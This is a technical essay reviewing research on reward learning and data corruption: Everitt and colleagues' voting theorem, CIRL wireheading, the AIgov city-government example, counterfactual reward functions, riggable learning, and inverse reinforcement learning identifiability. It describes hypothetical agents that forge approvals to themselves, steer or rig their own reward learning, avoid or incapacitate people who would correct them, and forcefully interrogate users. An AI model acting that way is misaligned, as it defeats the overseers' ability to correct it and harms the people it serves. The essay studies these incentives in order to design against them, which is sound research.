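Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational demonstrators and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions, and that stories may be biased depending on how people select them. Their favourable verdict on stories and careful evaluations therefore covers only faults in sensing and transmission. For other errors, they suggest combining sources, as people do when they learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgments. For example, a book on floor care might contradict the owner about bleach. However, the theorem depends on the number of places, and gives a book no extra weight for having a different author.

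The designers also have to know $q$. If they set it to 2 and three of the five rooms give the same false number, the robot will adopt that number with complete confidence. Counting rooms can be misleading because faults often have a common cause. For example, if all five rooms share one faulty radio link, they all fail together.

The model's earlier simplifications matter here too. If the robot weren't certain which room it was in, it couldn't tell which reports came from the same corrupt place. Corruption that changed with the robot's behaviour would also undermine the vote. Everitt and colleagues ask what would happen if an agent could build a "delusion box" around itself that controls everything it observes. Finally, the random walk works only if every state can be reached from every other, which isn't true if the robot can fall down the cellar stairs and be unable to get back up.

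### When demonstrations mislead the agent

Everitt and colleagues constructed an example in which CIRL fails to meet the conditions of Theorem 19 and the agent draws the wrong conclusion. The example contributed to a debate about "wireheading", in which an agent ends up in a state where its evidence makes things look much better than they are. Some researchers argued that CIRL agents were immune because they treat what they observe only as evidence about the true reward and have no incentive to falsify it. Others replied that these agents still observe the true reward only indirectly, through the person's actions, and so are as vulnerable as ordinary reinforcement learners.

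The example has two states, here a kitchen and a bathroom. The robot can reliably drive to either room, or it can wait. If it waits in the bathroom, its owner can steer it with an unreliable remote control with one button for each room. Pressing "kitchen" sends the robot to the kitchen with probability $1 - p$, and pressing "bathroom" sends it to the kitchen with probability $0.5 - p$. Otherwise it stays in the bathroom. If the robot waits in the kitchen, it stays there whichever button the owner presses. The robot doesn't know $p$.

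Every time the robot waits in the bathroom, it sees the owner press "bathroom", and half the time it ends up in the kitchen. It considers two explanations:

| | Steam makes the robot misread the button | The robot reads the button correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $p$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Room the owner prefers | Kitchen | Bathroom |
| Button she presses | Kitchen | Bathroom |
| Button the robot sees | Bathroom | Bathroom |
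| Chance of moving to the kitchen | $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ | $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ |

The explanations predict the same observations, so the robot can never tell them apart, however long it waits. (The text of Everitt and colleagues' paper reverses the direction of the move, but the diagram in the conference version shows it correctly.) If the robot starts by believing that misreadings are rare, it concludes that the owner prefers the bathroom and stays there permanently. If she actually prefers the kitchen, the robot's regret is as high as possible.

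All the arrows in the observation graph start from the bathroom. The owner's choices in the kitchen carry no information because they have no effect there. Each room's reward is observable from only one place, which may be corrupt, while the theorem requires either a safe vantage point or, with $q = 1$, at least three vantage points. If the remote also worked in the kitchen, the robot would have a second vantage point, but that would not be enough if the two disagreed, unless the robot knew that the kitchen was safe.

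The example also depends on the robot not knowing how the remote works. If it knew $p$ was 0.5, it would know that pressing "bathroom" never sends it to the kitchen, because $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. The first time it saw her press "bathroom" and then found itself in the kitchen, it would realise it had misread the button.

*CIRL Wireheading*, a post with an earlier version of the example, drew two objections from readers. One reader thought the problem came from giving the robot an action its owner lacks, since the robot can go from the kitchen to the bathroom but the owner can't send it there. The post's author replied that the robot could equally well end up in the bathroom by chance, and that the example needs only a robot that can insist on staying there. Another reader found the misread action artificial and suggested using a person who acts against her own preferences instead. The author agreed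 that drugs or propaganda could produce much the same result but preferred an example that works even with a rational person. He also argued that misreadings are plausible because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause neural networks to make surprising errors.

As a remedy, the post considers trusting an estimate only when several sources support it. This may help somewhat, but one could replace the bathroom with a cluster of corrupt rooms that all support each other. In the terms of Theorem 19, a house with such a cluster has a larger $q$ than the designers thought.

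The example shows that an agent can go wrong without wanting to falsify its evidence, which answers the argument that CIRL agents are immune. But Everitt and colleagues note that CIRL agents may still be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learners. A single bad sensor can mislead an ordinary learner, whereas misleading a CIRL agent took a much more elaborate construction.

### Why the theorem involves no extrapolation

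Theorem 19 requires a report on every state. The vote on the nursery's reward uses only reports about the nursery, and its result doesn't change what the robot believes about the attic. Even if the robot has learned the true reward of nine rooms, the tenth could still have any reward from 0 to 1 if every report about it is blank.

This remains true even without corruption. When $q = 0$, the robot can believe every report, but the condition of more than $2q$ vantage points still requires at least one report about each state.

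The model guarantees these reports by drawing the subject of each one at random. In the proof, every state is equally likely to be drawn, so the robot eventually hears about each state that it can observe. People don't choose their subjects at random. A novel is far more likely to describe a house fire than a robot deciding whether to move a half-finished jigsaw puzzle. Stories can describe any state, as Everitt and colleagues say, but a robot can't learn about a state from stories if no story describes it.

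The number of states also grows quickly. A house with 20 rooms, each either clean or dirty, has more than a million combinations, even without counting the robot's position. Everitt and Hutter evaluate whole histories, which are far more numerous. With 4 actions and 10 possible observations at each step, there are about 10 quadrillion ten-step histories. In their paper, Statement 11 relies on Theorem 19 but requires only "sufficiently rich" decoupled data. The theorem gives this phrase an exact meaning for a finite set of states, but nobody could supply a report on every history.

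The theorem therefore supports the modest reading of their claim about reach, in which someone has told the robot about the nursery, even when some reports are false, but it does not support the ambitious reading, in which nobody has mentioned the attic. Everitt and colleagues point out that with infinitely many states, an agent would have to "generalise insights between states".

Later work has studied missing rewards. In a monitored Markov decision process, a separate process called the monitor determines which rewards the agent sees, and the agent's actions can affect the monitor. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) gives an environment whose rewards are never observable as an example of a "hopeless" case. It also notes that requiring an agent to observe the reward for every state-action pair limits where a reward model is useful. *Model-Based Exploration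 in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a standard of success, minimax-optimality, for environments where some rewards may never be observable. A minimax policy performs as well as possible if the unknown rewards take their worst possible values. A robot that never receives information about the attic's reward can follow such a policy to avoid the worst outcomes, but it still won't learn what that reward is.

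## How can an agent be judged by data it cannot influence?

Theorem 19 assumes that false reports are a fixed feature of certain places. But an agent may be able to produce false reports itself, and it has a reason to do so if they raise its reward. One remedy is to judge its plans by data that its behaviour can't affect.

### A city government that approves its own actions

Everitt and Hutter describe an imaginary system called AIgov, which manages water, electricity, traffic and public funding for the city of AItopia. Residents can tell AIgov what they want, such as better-funded schools, by clicking a button on a website instead of writing to the local newspaper or waiting up to four years for the next election. While experimenting with a better version of the website, AIgov learns that it can submit any number of preferences to itself. It soon approves everything it does, including its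 own approvals, and the residents' preferences count for less and less.

The owner of a robot that sweeps dirt under the rug can correct it by sending new data. AIgov's residents can no longer do this, because their corrections have to pass through a channel that AIgov has filled with its own submissions. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes a similar problem in a design where authorised people upload new versions of an agent's reward function through a terminal, which by default gives the agent an incentive to manipulate those people.

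Everitt and Hutter distinguish two incentives an agent might have to corrupt its data. It has a direct data-corruption incentive if it prefers a corrupting plan because the false data raises the predictor's estimates, and an indirect one if it prefers the plan for any other reason. AIgov's forged approvals are an example of the direct incentive. If AIgov instead moves the website to a cheaper server to save money, and the server happens to lose every complaint from the harbour district, the incentive is indirect, even though the predictor now trains on a biased sample.

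An agent can have both incentives at once. Everitt and Hutter isolate the direct one by comparing two policies that lead to the same actions and observations but to different data. If the agent values the two policies differently, the difference must come from the data itself.

### Three ways to use a reward predictor

AIgov plans by simulating what would happen if it followed a policy. Each simulation includes AIgov's future actions and observations, and the feedback it would receive. Let $d_{<t}$ be the data AIgov has received before the current step $t$, and let $d_{t:k}$ be the simulated data from step $t$ to step $k$. Everitt and Hutter define three reward functions, which differ in the data the predictor trains on before it scores the plan.

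The stationary reward function uses only the data received so far:

$$\tilde R^{\text{stat}}_t = RP_t(ao_{1:k} \mid d_{<t}).$$

The dynamic reward function adds the data that the plan itself would produce:

$$\tilde R^{\text{dyn}}_t = RP_t(ao_{1:k} \mid d_{<t}\,d_{t:k}).$$

The counterfactual reward function replaces all of this with data $\tilde d_{1:k}$ that would have arrived if the agent had followed a default policy from the start:

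$$\tilde R^{\text{count}}_t = \sum_{\tilde d_{1:k}} \xi_{aod_{1:k}}\big(\tilde d_{1:k} \mid do(\pi_1 = \pi_{\text{default}})\big)\, RP_t(ao_{1:k} \mid \tilde d_{1:k}).$$

Here $\xi_{aod_{1:k}}$ stands for the agent's beliefs given the actual history, and the "do" expression means the agent imagines having run the default policy instead of its own. The agent doesn't know exactly what data it would have received, so it averages over the possibilities.

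Suppose residents have so far given well-funded schools a score of 0.7 and closed schools a score of 0.1. Nobody has mentioned the night bus. The predictor estimates 0.8 for cutting it, because that would save money. AIgov knows from its traffic records that hospital staff depend on the bus, and it expects their feedback to lower the estimate to 0.2. The default policy is to keep last year's services running and publish a monthly list of possible cuts, which residents can score. AIgov considers three plans:

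| Plan | Stationary | Dynamic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the schools | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cut the night bus | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Close the schools and submit a million approvals | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

With the stationary function, AIgov cuts the bus and reconsiders only after the complaints arrive. Everitt and Hutter make the same point about an agent that knows people object to stealing but steals anyway because its predictor hasn't learned this yet. With the dynamic function, AIgov anticipates the complaints about the bus, but it also anticipates its own forged approvals, so it closes the schools. Only the counterfactual function leads it to fund the schools.

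The counterfactual score for the bus depends on the monthly list, which supplies decoupled data. If residents could score only the services they were receiving, the simulated data would contain no opinions about a city without the bus, since the bus keeps running under the default policy. The estimate would then stay at 0.8, and AIgov would cut the bus.

### Why forged feedback can pay

Everitt and Hutter's Example 32 shows the direct incentive with a simple predictor, a table that lists histories and their rewards. For a history in the table, the predictor returns the most recent reward listed. For any other history, it returns the average of all the listed rewards. The true reward is always below one half. Two policies lead to the same actions and observations, but one leaves the data unchanged, while the other adds, at every step, an entry giving the current history a reward of 1.

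With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant reward of $r$ per step is worth

$$r\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{r}{1 - 0.9} = 10r.$$

Honest data is therefore worth at most 5 and corrupted data 10, so an agent with a dynamic reward function prefers to corrupt its data. Even if conditions improved so that the true reward were 0.95 at every step, the incentive would remain, because honest data would be worth only 9.5.

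A less naive predictor might respond to forged data with low estimates at first. Suppose honest work earns AIgov 0.5 per step, while forging earns nothing for $n$ steps, until the forged data outweighs the rest, and 1 per step after that. Forging is then worth $10 \times 0.9^n$, which exceeds the value of honest work, 5, for any $n$ up to 6. The designers could make the predictor learn more slowly so that forged data takes longer to raise its estimates, but the residents' genuine corrections would also take longer to work. They could also make AIgov more short-sighted. With a discount factor of 0.8, it would forge only if $n$ were at most 3, but it would also neglect projects with distant benefits. Everitt and Hutter mention both measures and both drawbacks.

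### Removing the direct incentive

The stationary function removes the direct incentive by ignoring future data, but it makes the agent time-inconsistent. Each new piece of data changes the reward function, so the agent may abandon a plan it made one step earlier. Everitt and Hutter compare this agent to a person who keeps making dental appointments and cancelling them at the last moment.

An agent that foresees these changes has a reason to prevent them, because a future correction is harmful according to its current reward function. It could, for example, incapacitate the people who would send the correction. Everitt and Hutter therefore recommend the stationary function only for agents that plan as if their current reward function would govern all their later actions.

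In the 2021 revision of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and Hutter work out what optimal agents of each type would do in a small grid. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, but a user corrects this if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1. An ordinary reinforcement learner makes both rewards positive and collects everything. An agent that uses its current reward function avoids the user if it foresees the correction, and gathers rocks. If it doesn't plan for changes to its reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

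Two other designs keep the dynamic function but change the predictor or restrict the agent's choice of plans. The integrated Bayesian predictor makes the prediction of reward part of the agent's own beliefs:

$$RP(ao_{1:k} \mid d_{1:k}) = \sum_{\dot R} \xi(\dot R \mid aod_{1:k})\,\dot R(ao_{1:k}).$$

It scores a history by averaging over all candidate true reward functions $\dot R$, each weighted by its current probability. A Bayesian agent can't plan to shift its own beliefs in a chosen direction. If AIgov knows that it wrote a million approvals itself, they are no evidence about what residents want. But full Bayesian reasoning often requires too much computation. The 2021 revision adds that designers must specify how likely each piece of data is under each true reward function, because the agent never observes true rewards from which it could learn this. If designers specify these likelihoods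 incorrectly, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

The corruption test is meant for a Bayesian predictor that is separate from the agent. It permits a plan only if the agent expects the predictor's belief in each candidate reward function to stay the same on average. Suppose the predictor assigns a 30 percent probability to residents wanting more parks. If AIgov assigns the same probability, an honest consultation passes, because the expected belief afterwards is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$. Submitting forged requests for parks fails, because it would be certain to raise the belief to 1.

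The test works badly when the agent knows more than the predictor. If AIgov is already sure that residents want parks, it expects even an honest consultation to raise the predictor's belief to 1, so there may be no plan that passes. Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the expected belief with what the agent would expect under a default policy, instead of with the current belief.

### What Theorems 26 to 29 prove

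Everitt and Hutter prove that each of these designs removes the direct incentive:

| Theorem | Reward function | Additional condition |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Stationary | The agent plans as if its current reward function would govern its later actions |
| 27 | Dynamic | The predictor is an integrated Bayesian one |
| 28 | Dynamic | The predictor is Bayesian, and both policies pass the corruption test |
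| 29 | Counterfactual | None |

All four theorems compare two policies that produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, whatever the true reward function is. Only the data may differ. To make this comparison possible, Everitt and Hutter give the agent a separate control for corrupting data, which it can use without changing its ordinary actions. The theorems show that the agent assigns the same value to both policies.

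For the stationary function, this follows almost immediately, because the score depends on past data and on the plan's actions and observations, all of which are the same for both policies. In the counterfactual case, real data matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. An agent can't expect evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction, so averaging over all the data that might arrive cancels out the effect of the real data.

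The premise is narrow. AIgov can't corrupt data without giving up other work, because it isn't repairing water mains while it writes to the website's database. Everitt and Hutter call the set-up "somewhat contrived" for another reason: a policy that receives better data would normally use it to act better, so two policies with identical behaviour can't both be making full use of what they learn. The theorems therefore show that false data has no value in itself, but the best available plan could still corrupt the data as a side effect, as the move to the cheaper server does.

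The formal definition is also broader than the verbal one. It counts any difference in value between the two policies as a direct incentive, so an agent that strictly preferred honest data would have one too.

### A corrupting action that reinforces itself

An indirect incentive is dangerous mainly if the false data leads the agent to keep corrupting the data. Otherwise the agent eventually moves on to a policy that leaves the data alone, and people can correct it. In Example 33, whenever the agent takes a certain action, the next data it receives assigns the maximum reward to taking that action again, which could create a loop.

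Suppose AIgov uses the stationary function and accidentally runs a script that submits an approval for running it again. AIgov had no reason to plan this, but the forged approval is now part of the data received so far, so the predictor gives a second run an estimate of 1. The second run produces an approval for a third, and AIgov may continue forever.

Decoupled data can prevent this. If residents had given the script a score of 0 before AIgov first ran it, AIgov would have had a reason not to try it. Suppose they had also given 0 to every step that follows a second run, whatever AIgov does then, and 0.4 to every step of ordinary work if AIgov stops after one run. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second run is worth 1 in total and ordinary work is worth 4, so AIgov goes back to work.

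Everitt and Hutter concede that one can always define a stronger corrupting action that overwrites enough of the earlier data to start a loop. In this example, a script that forged a reward of 1 for each of the next five steps would be strong enough, since $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66$ is about 4.1. If the predictor learned more slowly, the script might have to run several times before a loop started. Having residents score more of the possible consequences makes a loop harder to start, but no finite amount of data protects against every script.

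### Data from a world in which the agent behaved differently

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the counterfactual approach with an envelope that contains the agent's reward function. If the agent's instruction is to maximise whatever someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change the contents. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can insert a reward function of its own. A third version refers to what someone would have written during the next hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note is not evidence of what the person would have written.

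*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) points to a similar separation in counterfactual oracles. These question-answering systems never use an answer as training feedback if a human supervisor sees it.

To score the bus cut in this way, AIgov uses everything it has observed to estimate what kind of city it is in. For each possibility, it simulates a year under the default policy, trains a predictor on the simulated feedback and uses that predictor to score the cut. Suppose it assigns a 75 percent chance to feedback that would lead to a score of 0.1 and a 25 percent chance to feedback that would lead to 0.5. The average is $0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, as in the table.

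The method has some practical advantages. The reward function doesn't change as data arrives, so the agent is time-consistent, and the predictor doesn't have to be Bayesian. But the agent needs to predict how people would have behaved in a world that never existed. According to the 2021 revision, it can learn to do this if the causes of people's feedback are stable and work the same way in both worlds. The simulations also take a lot of computation, because in principle the agent has to repeat them at every step.

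Under Everitt and Hutter's own formula, such an agent can still ask for specific information, so their objection that it can't is too strong. Real data still counts as evidence about the environment, so AIgov can ask hospital staff about the night bus to predict how they would have scored it on the monthly list. The 2021 revision notes this incentive and warns that an agent might act on it by forcefully interrogating the user. But AIgov can't make the predictor train on the answer to a question that would never have come up under the default policy.

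Suppose AIgov proposes digging a tram tunnel under the hospital, and residents object. Under the default policy nobody would have proposed a tunnel, so the simulated data contains no objections, and the real ones don't lower the plan's score. The 2021 revision lists as a drawback that the agent may ignore a correction the user would not have made under the default policy. Yet people are most likely to need to correct AIgov when it does something the default policy would never do.

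Everitt and Hutter responded to this gap with their 2018 claim about decoupled data. If the simulated data included comments about drilling near old buildings, the predictor might give the tunnel a low score even though nobody had mentioned the tunnel. Whether it does depends entirely on how the predictor generalises. Theorem 29 doesn't settle this, because the theorem holds for every reward predictor, including one that gives a score of 1 to any plan it has no data about.

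### What an agent gains by steering its own learning

Armstrong and colleagues study the problem more generally. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts whichever answer it gets first. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor only 1, so the child would rather hear "banker".

The learning process is uninfluenceable if the child's questions only reveal a fact that was already settled. In symbols, the probability of a reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ has to be

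$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h),$$

where each $\mu$ is an environment the child might be in. The history can change how likely each environment is, but not which reward function goes with it. This holds if the parents are certain to agree. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this, the process is riggable: the child chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask.

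A weaker property, which Armstrong and colleagues call unriggability, requires only that the agent's actions leave the average reward function unchanged. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent with the same average rewards.

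A riggable process can lead an agent to waste reward. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, a child who knows she will say "banker" will still ask her, because that yields 9 and asking the father yields only 1. Yet asking her is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues show that relabelling the reward functions can turn any riggable process into one where the agent makes this kind of sacrifice.

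They also show that judging by a default policy makes any learning process uninfluenceable. They tested the idea in a 12-square grid where the agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and every step reduced the reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent adopted the first answer it heard, and if it asked nobody, it gave each career a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk to the mother, so the correct career was whatever she would say. The table gives the values of the policies the agents learned with Q-learning.

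| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own estimate | Ordinary agent, correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoided both parents and took the money, because any answer would have committed it to medicine. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer, even though his answer gave no information about the mother's. In the fourth, the counterfactual agent also asked the father, because his answer revealed what the mother would have said.

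These results are good evidence that the counterfactual agent doesn't steer its own learning, but they are no evidence that it learns the right thing, because the experiment defines the mother's answer as correct. If the father had been the wiser parent, the agent would have followed the wrong advice just as reliably. Armstrong and colleagues also note that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance to avoid rigging.

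### Choosing a default policy

Everitt and Hutter don't compare the two default policies they suggest, random and knowledge-seeking.

Suppose the default policy can put one of 100 proposals to AItopia's residents each week for them to score. A random policy covers about 41 different proposals in a year, because it repeats some. A knowledge-seeking policy, which chooses actions for what it expects to learn from them, would cover 52 and could favour the proposals whose scores were hardest to predict. The difference is much larger if a proposal becomes available only after a particular series of decisions. With ten decisions and four options for each, a random policy makes the right series about once in a million attempts, while a knowledge-seeking policy can aim for it.

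Rare data also has little effect on the result, because the counterfactual function weights each simulated year by its probability. If only 1 percent of the simulated years contained scores for the bus cut, and the predictor's estimate was 0.2 in those years and 0.8 in the rest, the average would be 0.794. Everitt and Hutter suggest combining a random policy with importance sampling, which simulates selected cases more often and then reduces their weight to compensate. This would help AIgov estimate the 0.794 average more precisely, but it wouldn't bring the average closer to 0.2.

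Neither a random policy nor a knowledge-seeking policy is sure to keep the simulated data clean. If one in 100 of AIgov's possible actions submits a forged approval, a random policy that takes 1,000 actions will submit about ten. If it also cuts residents' power at random, they will write mostly about power cuts. A knowledge-seeking policy does not aim for flattering feedback, but it might run the self-approving script to find out what happens, or provoke residents to see how they react.

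The 2021 revision is more cautious and defaults to a "safe" policy that influences the reward function as little as possible. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, an agent following this policy walks to the user, stays there, and correctly infers that diamonds are good. One visit is enough because the user has only two kinds of object to judge. In a city, a policy that did so little would leave most of AIgov's possible plans without any data, so designers have to balance the variety of the data against the policy's influence on the reward function.

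The most cautious default is to do nothing, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that even this default can lead to harmful influence. They consider an objective that scores each step by the preferences a person would have had at that time if the AI system had stayed inactive. In one of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and he would hate being a poet if he became one. Without the system's influence, he would keep his ambition, so the objective favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, even though by then he would score every step at −10.

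Derek's ambition is decoupled data because it concerns a life he has never tried. The system didn't influence the ambition, but the ambition is a poor guide to how that life would turn out. Under the default policy he never becomes a poet, so he never supplies better data. Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding the system to change how a person's preferences develop. Under that rule, the only optimal policy in most of their examples is to do nothing.

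## What can be inferred about situations that no data describes?

Decoupled data can inform a predictor about rooms the robot has never entered, but the predictor still needs a rule for situations the data leaves out. The tabular predictor in Everitt and Hutter's example of forged feedback uses about the simplest rule possible, which gives every unlisted history the average of the listed rewards (Definition 30).

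Suppose the owner has scored a muddy hallway at 0.2 and a clean kitchen at 0.8, both while the robot was in its charging cupboard. The predictor then returns 0.5 for a clean attic, a filthy attic and a house on fire. If she then scores ten more histories with clean kitchens at 0.8, all three estimates rise to 0.75, although she has not scored any attics or fires.

Everitt and Hutter chose this predictor to keep their examples clear, and they expect a practical one to be something like a deep neural network. But the owner's scores in this example contain no information about the attic, even though they are decoupled, accurate and free of the robot's influence. Extrapolation requires a further assumption about how rewards in different situations are related.

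### When reward is a weighted sum

A common assumption is that reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a situation:

$$R(s) = w_1x_1(s) + w_2x_2(s) + \dots + w_nx_n(s).$$

The designers choose the features $x_i$, and the robot has to learn the weights $w_i$. Suppose the three features are the numbers of rooms cleaned, hours of noise and broken vases. Rewards can now be any number, and the owner has accurately scored two days, Monday and Tuesday.

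| Situation | Rooms cleaned | Hours of noise | Broken vases | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 (scored) |
| Tuesday | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 (scored) |
| A day in a hotel | 40 | 14 | 0 | 66 (inferred) |
| Monday with a broken vase | 2 | 1 | 1 | Could be anything |

The two scores imply that a clean room is worth 2 and an hour of noise is worth −1, so the day in the hotel is worth $80 - 14 = 66$. The robot could also get this figure without working out the weights. The hotel's features equal 22 times Monday's minus 4 times Tuesday's, so its reward is $22 \times 3 - 4 \times 0 = 66$.

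The data determines a new situation's reward only if the situation's list of features is a linear combination of the lists in the data. The reward is then the same combination of the known rewards. Otherwise, some change to the weights alters the new reward but none of the rewards in the data. Scaling that change can give the new situation any reward at all, unless the designers know some limits on the weights.

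Neither scored day includes a broken vase, so the weight on vases could be −10, 0 or 1,000. A program that starts with every weight at zero and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors would leave this one at zero, because no error depends on it. It would then estimate 3 for a Monday with a broken vase. Its average error on days like those in the data would be zero, so measuring that error would not reveal the problem.

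Now the owner adds one hypothetical: "If you'd also broken a vase on Monday, I'd have given the day −7." The weight on vases must therefore be −10. The three scored situations determine all three weights, so the robot can calculate the reward of any situation that these features describe. For example, if it broke three vases in the hotel, the reward would be 36.

Decoupled data let the robot learn this without breaking anything. A score for a real accident would have determined the same weight, but the robot would have had to break a vase to get it.

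A situation's distance from the data doesn't determine whether the robot can infer its reward. The hotel differs from Monday by 38 rooms and 13 hours of noise, while the broken-vase Monday differs from Monday by a single vase. Yet before the hypothetical, the data determined the hotel's reward and left the broken-vase Monday's reward completely open. Distance does affect accuracy. If the owner had scored Monday 0.1 too high, the estimate for the hotel would be 2.2 too high, because the calculation multiplies Monday's score by 22.

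### When the features are wrong

These inferences are only as reliable as the features they use. Suppose the owner was thinking of a cheap glass vase when she gave her −7, and the house also contains her grandmother's urn, whose loss she would rate at −500. If the robot counts both objects as vases, it will rate the loss of the urn at −10 without indicating any uncertainty.

Some choice of three weights will always fit three independent scores, so the data so far couldn't have exposed the mistake, but a fourth score could. If the owner said that Monday with a broken urn would be worth −497, the robot would have two different scores for the same list of features, and no weights could fit both.

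A weighted sum can also fail because values aren't additive. The hotel calculation treats the fortieth clean room as worth as much as the first. If "rooms cleaned" counted every cleaning, the robot could get a total of 80 by cleaning the same room forty times.

Designers can reduce these risks by adding features, such as one for urns and another for repeated cleaning. But each new feature has its own weight, so the robot needs more independent data to identify the reward of an arbitrary situation. The tabular predictor is close to the extreme case, a model with a separate feature for every history. In that model, no history's features are a combination of other histories' features, so each score identifies only the reward of its own history.

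### What a person's choices leave open

People rarely score their days, so robots may have to learn from people's choices instead. If the owner prefers Monday to Tuesday, the robot learns only that $2w_1 + w_2 > w_1 + 2w_2$, so a clean room is worth more than an hour of noise. The weight on vases cancels out because no vase broke on either day. If she prefers Monday as it happened to the same day with a broken vase, the robot learns that this weight is negative, but −1 and −1,000 would both fit her preference.

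Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's reward function from her behaviour, usually on the assumption that she acts as well as possible by her own lights. A theorem by Ng and Russell from 2000 describes which reward functions fit. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, a policy $\pi$ is optimal for a list of state rewards $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

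$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

The matrices $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ give the probabilities of the next state under the policy and under action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward that the policy earns from each state. The inequality therefore means that the person can never gain by taking action $a$ once and then returning to her policy. Many reward functions usually satisfy the inequality. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it gives the person no reason to prefer one action over another.

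Amin and Singh consider some of this ambiguity harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so they differ only in units. They are more concerned with ambiguity that arises because the learner has watched the person in too few environments.

In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it when doing so doesn't lengthen the path. Moving the walls can distinguish these possibilities. If the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, y must be rewarding too. With a discount factor of 0.8 and no other rewards on the way, an agent that stays where it arrives would make this choice only if y's reward were at least $0.8^7$, or about 21 percent, of x's.

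A learner who can design any environment on a given set of states can provably identify the reward to any desired precision, apart from the choice of units. The learner first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between two states at a time. It then offers the agent a choice between staying in some state for certain and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The odds at which the agent is indifferent give that state's reward. Because the learner can test many states in the same environment, about 27 environments are enough for 1,024 states and a precision of 0.01.

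Amin and Singh admit that this much control is unrealistic. In a second setup, the learner could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid where the highest reward was 10. Even with the best combination of maze and settings they tried, the reward inferred from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

A robot could ask its owner about the same gambles, for instance whether she would rather have a flooded attic for certain or a 30 percent chance of losing the house. Her answers would be decoupled data, and they would reveal how bad a flood is as well as whether it is bad. But the method includes every state in at least one choice, so, like the voting theorem of Everitt and colleagues, it only shows how to learn about states that the data covers.

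An agent needs varied environments to identify the reward, even when a person actively helps it learn. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which aims to generalise to new tasks, points out that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was proposed for a single environment, so the reward remains unidentified.

### Separating present reward from future reward

A person may enter a room because she likes it or because of where it leads. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out exactly how much this ambiguity leaves unknown about her preferences. The paper assumes that she usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones, with probabilities given by a known formula. This makes her behaviour more informative, because how often she picks an action shows how much better or worse it is than the alternatives.

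Theorem 1 shows that the ambiguity remains even if the learner knows her policy perfectly. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function produces her policy and makes $v(s)$ the value of being in state $s$. In a house with 10 rooms and 4 actions in each, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each room have to add up to 1, so 10 numbers remain free, one for each room.

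Suppose the owner's discount factor is 0.9, and a second reward function matches her true one except that it subtracts 9 whenever she enters the kitchen from another room, adds 10 whenever she leaves it and adds 1 whenever she stays there. If she enters and leaves one step later, she loses 9 and then gains 10, which is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ at the time she enters. If she stays forever, the extra 1 per step is also worth 9 in total at the time she enters. The changes cancel out, so she behaves the same way under both reward functions.

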